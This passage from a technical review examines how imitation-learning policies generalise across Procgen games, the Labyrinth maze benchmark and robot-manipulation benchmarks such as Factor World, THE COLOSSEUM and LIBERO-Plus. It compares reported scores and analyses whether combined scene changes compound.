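Mediratta and colleagues compared behavioural cloning with three offline reinforcement learning methods, which learn from the same recordings but also use the rewards to estimate which actions lead to higher rewards later. They also tested two transformers that choose an action from the recent history of the game. Averaged over the 16 games, cloning scored highest on both training levels and new levels, and it had the best score on new levels in 12 of the games. However, every method that learned from recordings did worse on average than PPO, which could explore during training.

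Offline reinforcement learning should have an advantage when some of the recorded play is poor, because it can use the rewards to tell good moves from bad. Mediratta and colleagues found that it matched or beat cloning on mixed-quality recordings when they trained and tested on a single level. With mixed-quality recordings from 200 levels, cloning was better again, even on new levels. They suggest that offline methods are built to avoid actions missing from their data, which leaves them with poor options in unfamiliar states. A cloned policy, in their account, does what the expert did in the most similar state.

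The averages hide large differences between games, and raw scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a player with no skill would get. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) measured this for eight of the games by choosing actions at random. The table compares these random scores with Mediratta and colleagues' results with expert recordings. The two papers used different held-out levels, so small differences between the columns mean little.

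| Game | Cloning, training levels | Cloning, new levels | Best offline RL method, new levels | Random actions, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 9.48 | 8.26 | 7.74 | 3.28 |
| Miner | 12.36 | 7.85 | 2.21 | 1.17 |
| StarPilot | 20.91 | 17.69 | 22.88 | 1.67 |
| FruitBot | 27.35 | 21.18 | 25.22 | −2.66 |
| Dodgeball | 4.01 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Heist | 7.78 | 2.42 | 0.58 | 3.15 |

In CoinRun and StarPilot, the cloned policy keeps most of its score on new levels and does far better than random play. In Heist it does slightly worse than random play, so its score of 2.42 on new levels is not evidence that it has partly learned the game. In Maze its score also drops sharply, from 9.00 to 4.46, but there is no random score for comparison. Heist and Maze both require the player to plan a route through a new layout.

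A trained policy can do worse than chance because it is consistent. If it wrongly gives the highest probability to walking into a wall, it may do so until time runs out, while a random player eventually moves away and may find the gem by accident. Keshari suggests this as a likely reason why PPO agents in Miner scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled actions from the network's probabilities, but 0.60 when the same networks always took the most probable action. In FruitBot, always taking the most probable action was better, with 25.79 against 22.89. These were reinforcement learners, but a cloned policy also outputs probabilities, so two papers that choose actions differently could report different scores for the same cloned policy.

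In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a world model, a network that predicts the next image of a game from the previous ones and the player's actions, and then let an agent practise inside its predictions. They used seven Procgen games and a million transitions from 200 levels, a mixture of expert, mediocre and random play. Their agent beat cloning and five other offline methods on new levels in all seven games. In Maze, for example, it scored 5.41 against cloning's 4.03. In Heist it scored 2.91 against 2.1, an improvement of 38%, but both scores are below the 3.15 that Keshari measured for random actions.

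The scores of the two offline studies are also not directly comparable. Güzel and colleagues report 5.31 for cloning on new CoinRun levels, while Mediratta and colleagues report 7.77 with their own mixed recordings, higher than the world-model agent's 6.20. The most likely reason is that the recordings of Mediratta and colleagues contained no purely random play.

### More levels or more recordings of the same levels?

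Mediratta and colleagues compared the effects of adding demonstrations on familiar levels and collecting them on more levels. First they kept the same 200 levels and increased the recordings from one million transitions to ten million. Scores rose slightly on both training and new levels, and the gap between them stayed almost the same. Then they kept the total at one million transitions and increased the number of levels from 200 to as many as 100,000. Scores on training levels hardly changed, but scores on new levels rose substantially for every method.

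Spreading a million transitions across 100,000 levels still helped, even though that averages only ten steps per level. A typical episode is longer than that, so the recordings probably included no data from many of the levels.

In the second experiment, the expert changed along with the number of levels, because Mediratta and colleagues trained a new PPO agent on each set of levels and recorded its play. An expert trained on 10,000 levels may well play in a more general way than one trained on 200, so part of the improvement could come from better examples instead of more varied levels.

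*Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) found a similar pattern for agents that combine imitation with reinforcement learning. In MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, agents trained on 10,000 levels did about as well on new levels as on the training levels. In Procgen, agents trained on 200 levels did worse on new levels, but the gap narrowed as the number of training levels grew.

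Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They consider an expert who gives $n$ demonstrations on each of $m$ levels, and they prove that with high probability the cloned policy's average shortfall from optimal play, over all levels, is at most roughly

$$RH\left(\mathcal{E}_{\text{expert}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{fit}} + \sqrt{\frac{I\,|\mathcal{A}|\log(|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{\log(|\Pi|\,m/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

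Here $R$ is the highest total reward, $H$ is the length of an episode, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{expert}}$ is how often the expert departs from optimal play, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{fit}}$ is how often the clone departs from the expert on the recordings. $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from. The bound fails with probability at most $2\delta$. $I$ measures how much the expert's decisions draw on information about the particular level.

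More demonstrations per level shrink only the last term. The square root stays the same however large $n$ becomes, and halving it takes four times as many levels. This is an upper limit on the shortfall, so the policy may do better, but the bound agrees with what Mediratta and colleagues found.

Reducing $I$ also shrinks the square root, which suggests an easier remedy. Zisselman and colleagues had people play Maze and Heist on 200 training levels, with 20 successful runs per level. Some players saw the whole level and could head straight for the goal, while others saw only their immediate surroundings and had to search. Both sets of recordings contained the full image, so the two cloned policies got the same kind of input and differed only in the behaviour they copied.

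Both policies came close to the maximum score on training levels. On new levels, the policy that copied the searchers kept improving during training, while the other policy's score slowly fell. The searchers' runs were longer, averaging 51.6 steps in Maze against 28.6 for the full-view runs, so Zisselman and colleagues checked whether the extra steps explained the difference. On 100 maze levels, they increased the number of full-view runs from 2,000 to 4,600 to match the searchers' total number of steps, but the policy trained on them still overfitted.

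A plausible explanation is that the shortest path depends on every wall in the maze, and with 200 mazes, memorising the paths is easier than learning to work them out. Someone who sees only the nearest walls has to use habits that work in any maze, such as backing out of a dead end.

The idea also worked on a real robot arm that inserts pegs into holes. Zisselman and colleagues trained the arm on square and star-shaped pegs and tested it on a plus shape and an ellipse. With ordinary demonstrations, it succeeded in 20% of attempts on the plus and 17% on the ellipse. When they hid the shape of the hole from the demonstrators, it succeeded in 100% and 96%. Success on the two training shapes also rose, from about 70% to 96%, so some of the gain came from better peg insertion in general.

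### How Labyrinth works

Labyrinth, a maze benchmark by Gavenski and Rodrigues, is designed specifically for imitation learning. Each maze is a graph whose nodes are tiles, with an edge between two neighbouring tiles if the agent can walk from one to the other. The program adds a wall by removing an edge. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and if it walks into a wall, it stays where it is and loses a step.

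Representing mazes as graphs makes it easy to keep the training and test sets apart. For each new maze, the program computes a hash, a short code that depends on the walls, and uses it to make sure the maze is not already in the training, validation or test set. The same solution can still appear in more than one set, because two mazes that differ by one wall in a far corner count as distinct even if the same moves solve both.

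Researchers can choose the agent's start and goal positions. In the biased setting, the start is always the lower left corner and the goal the upper right, so most correct moves are up or right. In the unbiased setting, the start and goal are random tiles at least a chosen distance apart, and all four moves are about equally common.

Two variants make the task harder. In the key-and-door variant, the agent has to fetch a key before it can get through a door. The program finds every path from start to goal and puts the door on the last tile that all of them share, so the agent can't avoid it. It puts the key on a tile that none of the paths use, so the agent can't pick it up by accident.

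In the ice-floor variant, the maze has at least two solutions, and the program covers one of them with ice, except on tiles shared with other solutions. Stepping on ice ends the attempt. A researcher can then keep the same walls, start and goal but move the ice to the path that used to be safe, so an agent repeating its memorised route fails.

The program can also list all the solutions of a maze, so researchers know the best move from every tile. They can therefore check individual decisions as well as whether the agent reached the goal. Listing every solution would be practically impossible for a walking robot or most video games.

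### What six methods achieved

Gavenski and Rodrigues trained six methods on shortest-path demonstrations in 100 mazes of 5 by 5 tiles, using the biased setting. Three were cloning, GAIL and DAgger. A fourth, SQIL, turns imitation into reinforcement learning by rewarding the agent for demonstrated behaviour. The other two, BCO and IUPE, are given only the images and have to infer the expert's actions. The table shows how often each method reached the goal.

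| Method | Training mazes | New walls (test set) | Same walls, new start | Same walls, new start and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 37% | 2% | 40% | 0% |
| DAgger | 57% | 4% | 62% | 0% |
| GAIL | 61% | 3% | 68% | 0% |
| BCO | 70% | 3% | 73% | 0% |
| SQIL | 4% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| IUPE | 75% | 5% | 80% | 0% |

No method solved more than 5% of the new mazes. With 100 test mazes, the differences in that column are too small to rank the methods. All six did slightly better from a new start than from the original one, probably because the original start is the corner farthest from the goal.

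Smaller mazes were much easier. In 3 by 3 mazes, cloning solved 66% of the test set and 53% of the training set, a difference of only four mazes, since each set had 32. Gavenski and Rodrigues point out that small mazes often share solutions. A 3 by 3 grid has only 6 routes from the lower left corner to the upper right that use only moves up and right. A 4 by 4 grid has 20 and a 5 by 5 grid has 70, so a memorised route is much less likely to fit a new maze of those sizes.

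### Had the improved policy learned to navigate?

Cloning solved only 37% of the mazes it had trained on, so its 2% on new mazes may reflect poor training as much as poor generalisation. Gavenski and Rodrigues therefore trained it ten times longer, for 10,000 passes through the data. It then solved all the training mazes and 34% of the new ones. With ResNet-18, a larger and more modern image-processing network, it again solved all the training mazes and 53% of the new ones. Cloning is the simplest of the six methods, but this last result is more than ten times the best score on new mazes in the table.

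They conclude that even this policy had only learned better features for recognising which action goes with which image, and had not learned to navigate. Their evidence is that a better network raised the scores but still left a large gap between training and test mazes.

They are right that the policy had not learned a general method. A simple search algorithm solves any maze of any size, but this policy failed on almost half of the new mazes, even though they had the same size, start and goal as the training mazes. It may still have learned something about navigation. In the earlier experiment with six methods, Gavenski and Rodrigues looked at which training images the networks of cloning and similar methods treated as most like a given new image. These images often showed the agent somewhere else but with similar walls around it. If the improved policy works the same way, it has learned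 to respond to the walls around the agent wherever it is in the maze, which is part of what navigation requires.

The 0% scores with a new start and goal come from the original, poorly trained networks, so they are weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion than they appear. The test is also unfair to a learner trained in the biased setting. The goal was in the upper right corner in every demonstration, so "go to the blue tile" (the goal marker) and "go to the upper right corner" required the same moves. A policy could be excellent at finding its way to that corner and still score 0% when the goal moves. Testing for navigation would require demonstrations with different goal positions.

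The best reason to doubt the 53% is that a simpler habit might achieve much of it. In the biased setting, a policy that moves up or right whenever no wall is in the way will solve some mazes without any planning. A policy might also choose among familiar routes, since 100 training mazes could cover many of the 70 routes that only go up and right. Running a hand-written up-or-right rule on the same test mazes would show how much of the 53% the habit could account for. A more direct check is possible because Labyrinth's best moves are known. If the policy chooses correctly at junctions where the best move is left or down, it must be doing more than following the habit.

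Until somebody does this, one can say only that the policy responds to walls it has never seen, often well enough to reach the goal. The Procgen results suggest that the policy would do better with more than 100 training mazes.

### What a single seed mixes together

A new Procgen seed changes the layout, the artwork and the positions of objects at once. The drop from 9.00 to 4.46 in Maze could mean that the policy can't find its way through unfamiliar corridors, or that it doesn't recognise corridors in unfamiliar colours. The two failures would need different remedies, but they can't be distinguished by the score alone. MAGICAL's All variant has the same problem, but MAGICAL also has variants that change one thing at a time.

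The seed also affects how hard a level is. Cobbe and colleagues note that difficulty varies a lot between levels even within the easy or hard setting. If the test levels happen to be harder than the training levels, even a policy that generalises perfectly will score lower on them. Keshari therefore recommends measuring the random score on both sets. In Heist, random actions scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones. That difference of about 0.4 may be chance, but it is a reason not to read much into gaps of this size.

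Gavenski and Rodrigues similarly complain that random sampling of levels makes the difficulty of generalising vary between runs. They also object that researchers cannot fully reproduce procedurally generated datasets. This objection is weaker for the Procgen recordings of Mediratta and colleagues, who published them with a fixed split of the seeds.

Labyrinth separates some of the changes that Procgen mixes. All its mazes look alike, so unfamiliar artwork can't explain a failure, and the columns of the table above show the effects of different changes. IUPE scored 75% on the training mazes, 80% with a new start and 5% with new walls. A single score averaged over all the changes would have hidden this difference. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) similarly divides its tests of navigation inside buildings, first giving the agent new pairs of start and goal in familiar buildings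 and then testing it in buildings it has never seen.

The separation in Labyrinth is incomplete, though. The results include no condition in which only the goal moves, so readers have to infer the effect of moving it from the difference between the last two columns. New walls can still make a maze easier or harder by changing the length of the route or the number of dead ends. And because the artwork never changes, Labyrinth can't be used to test whether a policy that has learned to navigate would still do so in a maze of another colour. Procgen varies the artwork, but always together with everything else.

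## Which changes of scene hurt robot policies most, and do changes compound?

Unlike Procgen, the simulated robot-arm benchmarks Factor World (2023) and THE COLOSSEUM (2024) let researchers change one property of the scene, such as the lighting, or several at once. The policies in the original papers are small by current standards, but other researchers have kept running THE COLOSSEUM, so scores on the same changes are available from several years.

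### Factor World

Xie and colleagues built Factor World on Meta-World, an older set of tasks in which a simulated arm always works at the same table in front of the same background. They gave 19 tasks 11 adjustable factors: lighting; distractors; the textures of the table, background and objects; the size, shape and starting position of the objects; the positions of the table and camera; and the arm's starting pose.

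Their experiments used three of the tasks (moving a block to a goal, moving a block from one bin to another, and opening a door) and seven of the factors. They left out the size and shape of objects because a scripted expert that can handle any object is hard to write, and the arm's starting pose because engineers can usually keep it fixed. The objects' starting positions varied in every episode, in both training and testing, so new positions weren't a test of generalisation.

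For each task, the scripted expert gave 1,000 or 2,000 demonstrations, spread over 5 to 100 training environments that differed in factors such as lighting, textures and distractors. Xie and colleagues trained a small network on these demonstrations by behavioural cloning, then gave one factor 100 new values and measured how far the success rate fell. They had kept the new textures and distractors out of the training data.

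New lighting and new distractors caused the least trouble, followed by new backgrounds. Changes to table texture and table position were harder and about equal to each other, as were changes to object texture and camera position. The largest gap fell from about 0.4 to below 0.1 as the number of training environments rose from 5 to 100.

This order depends on how strong each change was. In the main comparison, the camera moved by at most 2.5 centimetres in each direction. When Xie and colleagues tripled that range in both training and testing, the gap roughly doubled. There is no natural way to compare centimetres of camera movement with a new tablecloth, so a ranking of factors holds only for the strengths the researchers chose.

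Xie and colleagues also replaced the first part of their network with a pretrained image encoder, either R3M, which was trained on videos of people, or CLIP, which was trained on pictures with captions. Policies with these encoders did well in the training environments but succeeded much less often in new ones. Those with R3M generalized well only to new distractors. Those with CLIP did better than the small network on new object textures, but about the same on most other factors.

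### THE COLOSSEUM

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) uses 20 tasks from RLBench, a popular collection of simulated tasks for one robot arm. The tasks range from opening a drawer to setting up a chess piece, and 14 factors can be changed. Six are the colour, texture and size of the object the robot handles, such as a wine bottle, and of the object that receives it, such as a rack. Six more describe the surroundings: light colour, table colour, table texture, background texture, distractors and camera position. The other two are friction and mass.

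Every policy trains on 100 demonstrations per task that include none of these changes, and then gets 25 test episodes for each combination of task and factor. Some combinations don't exist. For example, opening a drawer involves no receiving object. The strength of a change also differs between tasks. The ball in the basketball task can shrink or grow by 25%, but the hockey stick by only 5%.

Pumacay and colleagues tested five policies. R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP are 2D methods, which pass ordinary colour images through a frozen pretrained encoder. PerAct and RVT are 3D methods, which also use depth cameras. PerAct divides the workspace into small cubes and predicts which one the gripper should move to. RVT builds a cloud of coloured points, draws it from new viewpoints, and marks the target in those drawings. VoxPoser uses no demonstrations and instead has a large language model write code that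 marks where the gripper should go.

The averages below come from the paper's results for the individual tasks.

| Policy | Type | No changes | All changes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3M-MLP | 2D | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| MVP-MLP | 2D | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| PerAct | 3D | 34.5% | 7.2% |
| RVT | 3D | 43.6% | 6.4% |
| VoxPoser | no training on the tasks | 5.4% | 6.0% |

Pumacay and colleagues found that success falls by 30–50% when one aspect of the scene changes and by at least 75% when all the changes are made together. Distractors and changes to the colour of the handled object or the light reduced success most. They also concluded that 3D methods are more robust than 2D methods.

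There is little evidence for the conclusion about 2D methods. A policy that succeeds 3% of the time has about 15 successes in 500 attempts, so a few more or fewer would greatly change the measured percentage drop. For example, MVP-MLP's score rose from 3.4% to 3.8% when distractors were added. This is a difference of only two successes, but Pumacay and colleagues took it as a sign that pretraining on cluttered real-world pictures is valuable.

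The 3D methods are clearly better at the tasks themselves, but depth may not be the only reason. The 2D methods had about 3 million trainable parameters, compared with more than 30 million for PerAct and RVT, and had to output exact coordinates instead of choosing a location on a grid or an image.

VoxPoser is an exception to the 75% fall. It succeeded at only two tasks, throwing a basketball into a hoop and sliding a block to a target, but it did slightly better on both when every change was applied at once. Pumacay and colleagues attribute this to the large pretrained models it uses. Another likely reason is that they labelled the objects by hand for VoxPoser, so its success depended less on recognising them.

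### Later scores on THE COLOSSEUM

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) compiled results for PerAct, RVT and later policies in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation*. The later policies include RVT-2, the successor to RVT, and SAM2Act, which builds on a large pretrained vision model. The table shows the percentage change in each policy's success under some of the single changes, relative to its success without perturbations.

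| Change | PerAct | RVT | RVT-2 | SAM2Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the handled object | −30 | −40 | −22 | 0 |
| Size of the handled object | −14 | −16 | −6 | −8 |
| Light colour | −16 | −22 | −14 | +1 |
| Table texture | −33 | +4 | −17 | +1 |
| Distractors | −21 | −57 | −10 | −4 |
| Background texture | −3 | +6 | +1 | +6 |
| Camera position | +5 | −3 | −5 | +2 |

PerAct and RVT each lose about 17% on average across 12 single changes. The 30–50% in the original summary is much higher because it describes the changes that hurt them most. Pumacay and colleagues trained and tested each policy only once, so differences of a few percent, such as PerAct's apparent improvement when the camera moves, are weak evidence.

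SAM2Act's success rate drops by only 3.7% on average, and the colour changes that hurt the 2024 policies hardly affect it. Its success rate without perturbations is 64.7%, so a low baseline doesn't explain the small drop.

Other recent policies are VLAs that take 3D input. *ActiveVLA* (2026), which chooses informative viewpoints, averaged 65.9% over 14 conditions, including the one with all the changes. RVT-2 averaged 56.7% over the same conditions, based on scores reported in *BridgeVLA* (2025). In *BridgeVLA++*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added a memory to BridgeVLA. Success rose from 18.7% to 38.9% with all changes at once, and from 51.8% to 61.6% with distractors. A memory helped Shi and colleagues' own policy much less, raising its average over the single changes from 61.5% to 61.9%.

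Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) introduced the benchmark's successor, *Colosseum V2*, which has 28 tasks, some for two arms, and 200 test episodes per condition instead of 25. They compared ACT, a small policy that learns only from the benchmark's demonstrations, with the pretrained VLA π0.5. Visual changes lowered ACT's success by about 29% on average, and π0.5's by 8% to 10%. Some of this difference may come from π0.5's lower starting point. It succeeded in 12.6% of the unperturbed two-arm episodes, compared with 44.5% for ACT.

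Unlike Factor World and THE COLOSSEUM, Colosseum V2 counts new starting positions of the objects as a change. New positions were one of the most harmful changes for both ACT and π0.5. On the two-arm tasks they lowered success by 40.9% for ACT and 51.4% for π0.5, so extensive pretraining did not protect π0.5 as it did against new colours. This fits MAGICAL's results on new layouts. Making the handled object larger, by contrast, often made a task easier.

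### Is there a general order of difficulty?

New backgrounds are fairly harmless in both of the older benchmarks. Which other changes hurt most depends heavily on the policy and its training data.

New camera positions were among the hardest changes in Factor World but barely reduced the performance of the 3D policies in THE COLOSSEUM. The 3D policies use the known position of each camera to combine the images into one model of the scene. When a camera moves, they receive its new position, so the model stays almost the same. A 2D policy has to infer from the images alone that the camera has moved and the objects have not. The 3D policies' robustness therefore depends on someone measuring the camera's position.

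Policies handled distractors easily in Factor World, but distractors severely hurt RVT's performance in THE COLOSSEUM, probably because the demonstrations differed. Factor World's training environments already contained distractors, so the test only replaced them with others. THE COLOSSEUM's demonstrations had no added distractors, so training never required RVT to distinguish the relevant object from irrelevant ones.

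How hard a factor is depends on the policy and its demonstrations. A factor tends to be easy when the policy's inputs compensate for changes in it, as depth and known camera positions do for viewpoint, or when it already varied in the demonstrations.

### Does the correct action really stay the same?

Pumacay and colleagues assume that their changes are a case of covariate shift. If $x$ is what the policy observes and $y$ is the action, this means

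$$p_{\text{test}}(x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$$

The policy receives new observations, but the right response to each observation is the same as before. This assumption is reasonable for changes in colour and size. A green bottle belongs in the rack as much as a red one does. A bigger bottle needs a different grasp, but its size is visible in the camera images, so a single rule from images to actions can cover both bottles.

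Friction and mass are different because they don't show in a camera image. A block that weighs five times as much looks the same at the start of the episode. If it needs a firmer push, the correct action has changed but the observation hasn't, which is the opposite of covariate shift. Pumacay and colleagues describe mass as a factor that requires the gripper to adapt its force.

Shi and colleagues define this kind of problem precisely. Let $h$ and $h'$ be two histories of what the robot has seen and done, ending in observations $o$ and $o'$ that look alike, and let $g$ be the instruction. The task depends on a hidden state if the best policy $\pi^*$ would act differently in the two cases:

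$$o \approx o', \qquad \pi^*(\cdot \mid h, g) \neq \pi^*(\cdot \mid h', g)$$

The examples are about memory. A robot that must press a button three times sees much the same scene after the second press as after the third, so it has to remember how many presses it has made. An unknown mass could fit the definition too, because the robot might learn from its first push how heavy the block is. A policy that looks only at the current image cannot use that information.

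In THE COLOSSEUM, however, a policy cannot choose how hard to push. It sets only the gripper's target position and orientation and whether the gripper is open or closed, and a motion planner works out the movement. The scripted expert works in the same way, moving through points that depend on the object's position and size but apparently not on its weight. By the expert's standard, the correct action is therefore the same for a heavy block as for a light one, so the assumption still holds. But the test can then measure only whether the usual motion still works, not whether a policy can adapt to a weight it cannot see.

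Even that measurement is thin. The paper gives friction and mass results for four tasks, and on two of them, hitting a ball with a hockey stick and wiping a desk, no policy succeeded in more than 4% of attempts even without changes. The 2D policies and VoxPoser never succeeded on any of the four. That leaves two policies on two tasks:

| Policy and task | No changes | New friction | New mass |
|---|---|---|---|
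| PerAct, dragging a block with a stick | 36% | 12% | 24% |
| PerAct, scooping up a block | 76% | 64% | 64% |
| RVT, dragging a block with a stick | 84% | 88% | 88% |
| RVT, scooping up a block | 80% | 72% | 68% |

The largest drop, from 36% to 12%, is from nine successes to three. Among eight comparisons, one difference of this size could well be due to chance. Pumacay and colleagues conclude that RVT handles physical changes better than PerAct, but these counts are too small to support that firmly.

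Hidden changes in friction barely lowered scores in MAGICAL, but its robot gets a new image at every small step, so it can see when a block has moved less than expected and keep pushing. PerAct and RVT get a new image only after completing a whole movement, so they have fewer chances to correct a movement that goes wrong.

Later researchers have mostly dropped friction and mass. Shi and colleagues report an average over the other 12 factors, and *BridgeVLA* has no columns for either in its results. Morgan and colleagues left both out of Colosseum V2 and list uncertain friction among the effects their simulation does not capture.

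### Two meanings of "compound"

To tell whether two changes compound, such as drawing the curtains and moving the camera, we need to know what success rate to expect if they don't. Researchers have used two baselines for this expected rate, and the choice between them can reverse the answer.

Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate without changes, $s_{10}$ the rate with only the first change, $s_{01}$ the rate with only the second, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Xie and colleagues compare $s_{11}$ with the worse of the two single scores:

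$$\frac{s_{11} - \min(s_{10}, s_{01})}{\min(s_{10}, s_{01})}$$

A result of zero means the milder change did no extra harm, as we would expect if every attempt that fails under the milder change also fails under the harsher one.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, a benchmark that applies seven kinds of change to LIBERO's tasks, use a covariance instead. They imagine equally many attempts in each of the four conditions and consider only the successes. Let $D_1$ be 1 if a successful attempt took place under the first change and 0 otherwise, and define $D_2$ in the same way for the second change. With $S = s_{00} + s_{10} + s_{01} + s_{11}$, the covariance of $D_1$ and $D_2$ among the successes is

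$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}}{S} - \frac{(s_{10} + s_{11})(s_{01} + s_{11})}{S^2}$$

The first term is the share of successes that happened under both changes. The second is the share expected if the two changes were unrelated among the successes. A negative $\Delta$ means successes under both changes are rarer than expected.

The formula becomes clearer with a common denominator. The numerator is then $s_{11}(s_{00} + s_{10} + s_{01} + s_{11}) - (s_{10} + s_{11})(s_{01} + s_{11})$, and most of its terms cancel:

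$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}\,s_{00} - s_{10}\,s_{01}}{S^2}$$

So $\Delta$ is zero exactly when $s_{11}s_{00} = s_{10}s_{01}$. Dividing both sides by $s_{00}$ gives the success rate that this method treats as normal:

$$s_{11} = \frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

The effects of the changes multiply, so if one change leaves two thirds of the original successes and another leaves half, the two together should leave a third.

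A hypothetical policy succeeds in 90% of attempts without changes, 60% with new lighting, 50% with a new camera position and 40% with both changes. By Xie and colleagues' measure, the combination is 20% worse than the harsher change alone, so the changes compound. But 40% is above the multiplied baseline of $0.6 \times 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.33$, and Fei and colleagues' $\Delta$ is about +0.01, so by their measure the policy handles the combination better than expected.

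### What happened with two changes

Xie and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of their seven factors in simulation. For 16 of the pairs, the score with both changes was within 6% of the worse score with only one. Two of the other five pairs, distractors with new object textures and distractors with new lighting, were easier than the harsher change alone. Xie and colleagues concluded that most changes do not compound and that researchers can study each factor separately.

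Fei and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that succeeds in 97.1% of LIBERO's ordinary episodes, on all 15 pairs of six changes, with 2,000 attempts per condition. The covariance was negative for every pair, and significantly so for 12 of them by a chi-square test. The other three pairs all involved lighting, one of the mildest changes. Fei and colleagues describe generalisation as intrinsically non-decomposable.

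One might suspect that the two groups disagree only because they used different baselines, but this can't be the whole reason. Suppose that neither change helps the policy, so $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ are both at most $s_{00}$. The multiplied baseline is the worse single score times the better single score divided by $s_{00}$:

$$\frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}} = \min(s_{10}, s_{01}) \times \frac{\max(s_{10}, s_{01})}{s_{00}} \leq \min(s_{10}, s_{01})$$

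The fraction on the right is at most 1, so the multiplied baseline is never higher than the worse single score. Fei and colleagues found results below the multiplied baseline. Those results are therefore also below the worse single score, so they would count as compounding under Xie and colleagues' measure too.

The table confirms this for six of the 15 pairs, using Fei and colleagues' success rates and 97.1% as the score without changes.

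| Pair of changes | Each alone | Both | Compared with worse single score | Compared with multiplied baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, lighting | 85.8%, 82.1% | 67.1% | −18% | −7% |
| Object layout, lighting | 71.8%, 82.1% | 57.2% | −20% | −6% |
| Background, camera | 85.8%, 57.3% | 37.7% | −34% | −25% |
| Camera, image noise | 57.3%, 71.5% | 36.7% | −36% | −13% |
| Arm's starting pose, image noise | 39.1%, 71.5% | 22.2% | −43% | −23% |
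| Camera, arm's starting pose | 57.3%, 39.1% | 19.1% | −51% | −17% |

Over all 15 pairs, the joint score is 18% to 51% below the worse single score, whereas most of Factor World's pairs were within 6%.

It is hard to judge the size of an effect from the covariance. For background and camera, the covariance is only about −0.016, but the policy's success rate was 37.7%, compared with the multiplied baseline's prediction of about 51%.

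### What happened with many changes

THE COLOSSEUM tests the same question with a dozen factors by changing them all at once. The combined changes clearly hurt policies more than the worst single change does. RVT-2, for example, succeeds in 53.0% of episodes under its worst single change but in only 15.6% under all of them, a relative drop of 71%.

A dozen small losses can add up to a large one even if the changes don't interact, so the multiplied baseline is more informative here. The last column of the next table multiplies each policy's relative losses under the 12 single changes in Shi and colleagues' compilation.

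| Policy | No changes | Average of single changes | All at once | All at once if losses multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerAct | 34.5% | 28.7% | 7.2% | about 4% |
| RVT | 43.6% | 36.3% | 6.4% | about 3% |
| RVT-2 | 67.8% | 59.5% | 15.6% | about 19% |
| SAM2Act | 64.7% | 62.3% | 26.9% | about 43% |

The figures in the last column are probably too low, because not every change applies to every task and some tasks are robust to almost all of them. PerAct, for instance, still closed the laptop lid in 80% of episodes with all the changes applied. PerAct's and RVT's falls of about 80% are therefore roughly what one would expect from many separate losses, without any interaction between the changes.

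SAM2Act, by contrast, loses so little under single changes that it should keep about two thirds of its success, or more, when all the changes are combined, but it keeps only about two fifths. A buyer who saw only its average single-change loss of 3.7% would badly overestimate how well it copes in a room where everything is new.

A possible explanation is that a good policy has some margin for error. Suppose a gripper can miss the centre of a handle by up to 10 millimetres and still grasp it. A new texture might shift the policy's aim by 6 millimetres, and a coloured light by another 6. Neither shift would cause a failure alone, but the two together would if they were in the same direction. Such a policy would look almost perfect on single changes and still fail on combinations. No one seems to have checked whether SAM2Act fails in this way.

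Part of the drop in score when all the changes are applied together comes from the changed scenes being harder in themselves, rather than from a failure to generalise. When Pumacay and colleagues trained PerAct on demonstrations that contained all the changes, its score in those scenes rose by 21.1 percentage points, to about 28%. That was still lower than the 34.5% it achieved when trained and tested in ordinary scenes.

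### Why did Factor World's pairs not compound?

One reason may be that the individual changes were too mild to show compounding. The multiplied baseline is lower than the worse single score by the share of successes that the milder change removes. If that share is less than 6%, losses that multiply perfectly still give a result inside Xie and colleagues' 6% band. For example, if a policy succeeds 90% of the time without changes, and 86% and 80% of the time with each change alone, the multiplied baseline is 76.4%, which is 4.4% below the worse single score. Factor World's gaps were small when the policy had trained in many environments, so a result inside the band does not rule out losses that multiply.

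In Fei and colleagues' experiment, even the mildest change, a new background, reduced successes by 12%. Some of their changes were also far stronger than Factor World's. Their camera could swing around the scene by 15 degrees or more, or move to twice its usual distance, while Factor World's moved by a few centimetres. The size of the effects explains why their results fall outside the band, but not why they also fall below the multiplied baseline.

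The choice of factors makes little difference. Fei and colleagues included image noise and the arm's starting pose, which Xie and colleagues did not test. Without those two factors, the remaining pairs still score 18% to 37% below the worse of the two single-factor scores.

The models also differ in size. Xie and colleagues used a small network with a few layers, while OpenVLA-OFT has about seven billion parameters. It seems unlikely that a larger, pretrained model would handle combinations worse because of its size, but the two models learned in very different ways, so the comparison can't rule this out.

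Variety in the training data seems the most plausible remaining explanation. Factor World's policies learned from 5 to 100 environments that differed in all the factors at once, so their training included combinations of unusual lighting, textures and camera positions. OpenVLA-OFT had learned LIBERO's tasks from demonstrations without these changes, and the policies in THE COLOSSEUM also trained on unchanged scenes. A policy trained in a single setting can succeed there with features that barely tolerate each change, but training on many combinations tends to encourage features that work in all of them.

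This is still a guess, because the two studies differ in many ways. It would be fairly easy to test by measuring Factor World's pairs of changes separately for policies trained in 5 and in 100 environments, using both baselines. Fei and colleagues could also rerun their pairs on a second version of OpenVLA-OFT, which they trained on more than 20,000 demonstrations in varied scenes. They report this version's results for single changes, but report results for pairs only for the original model.

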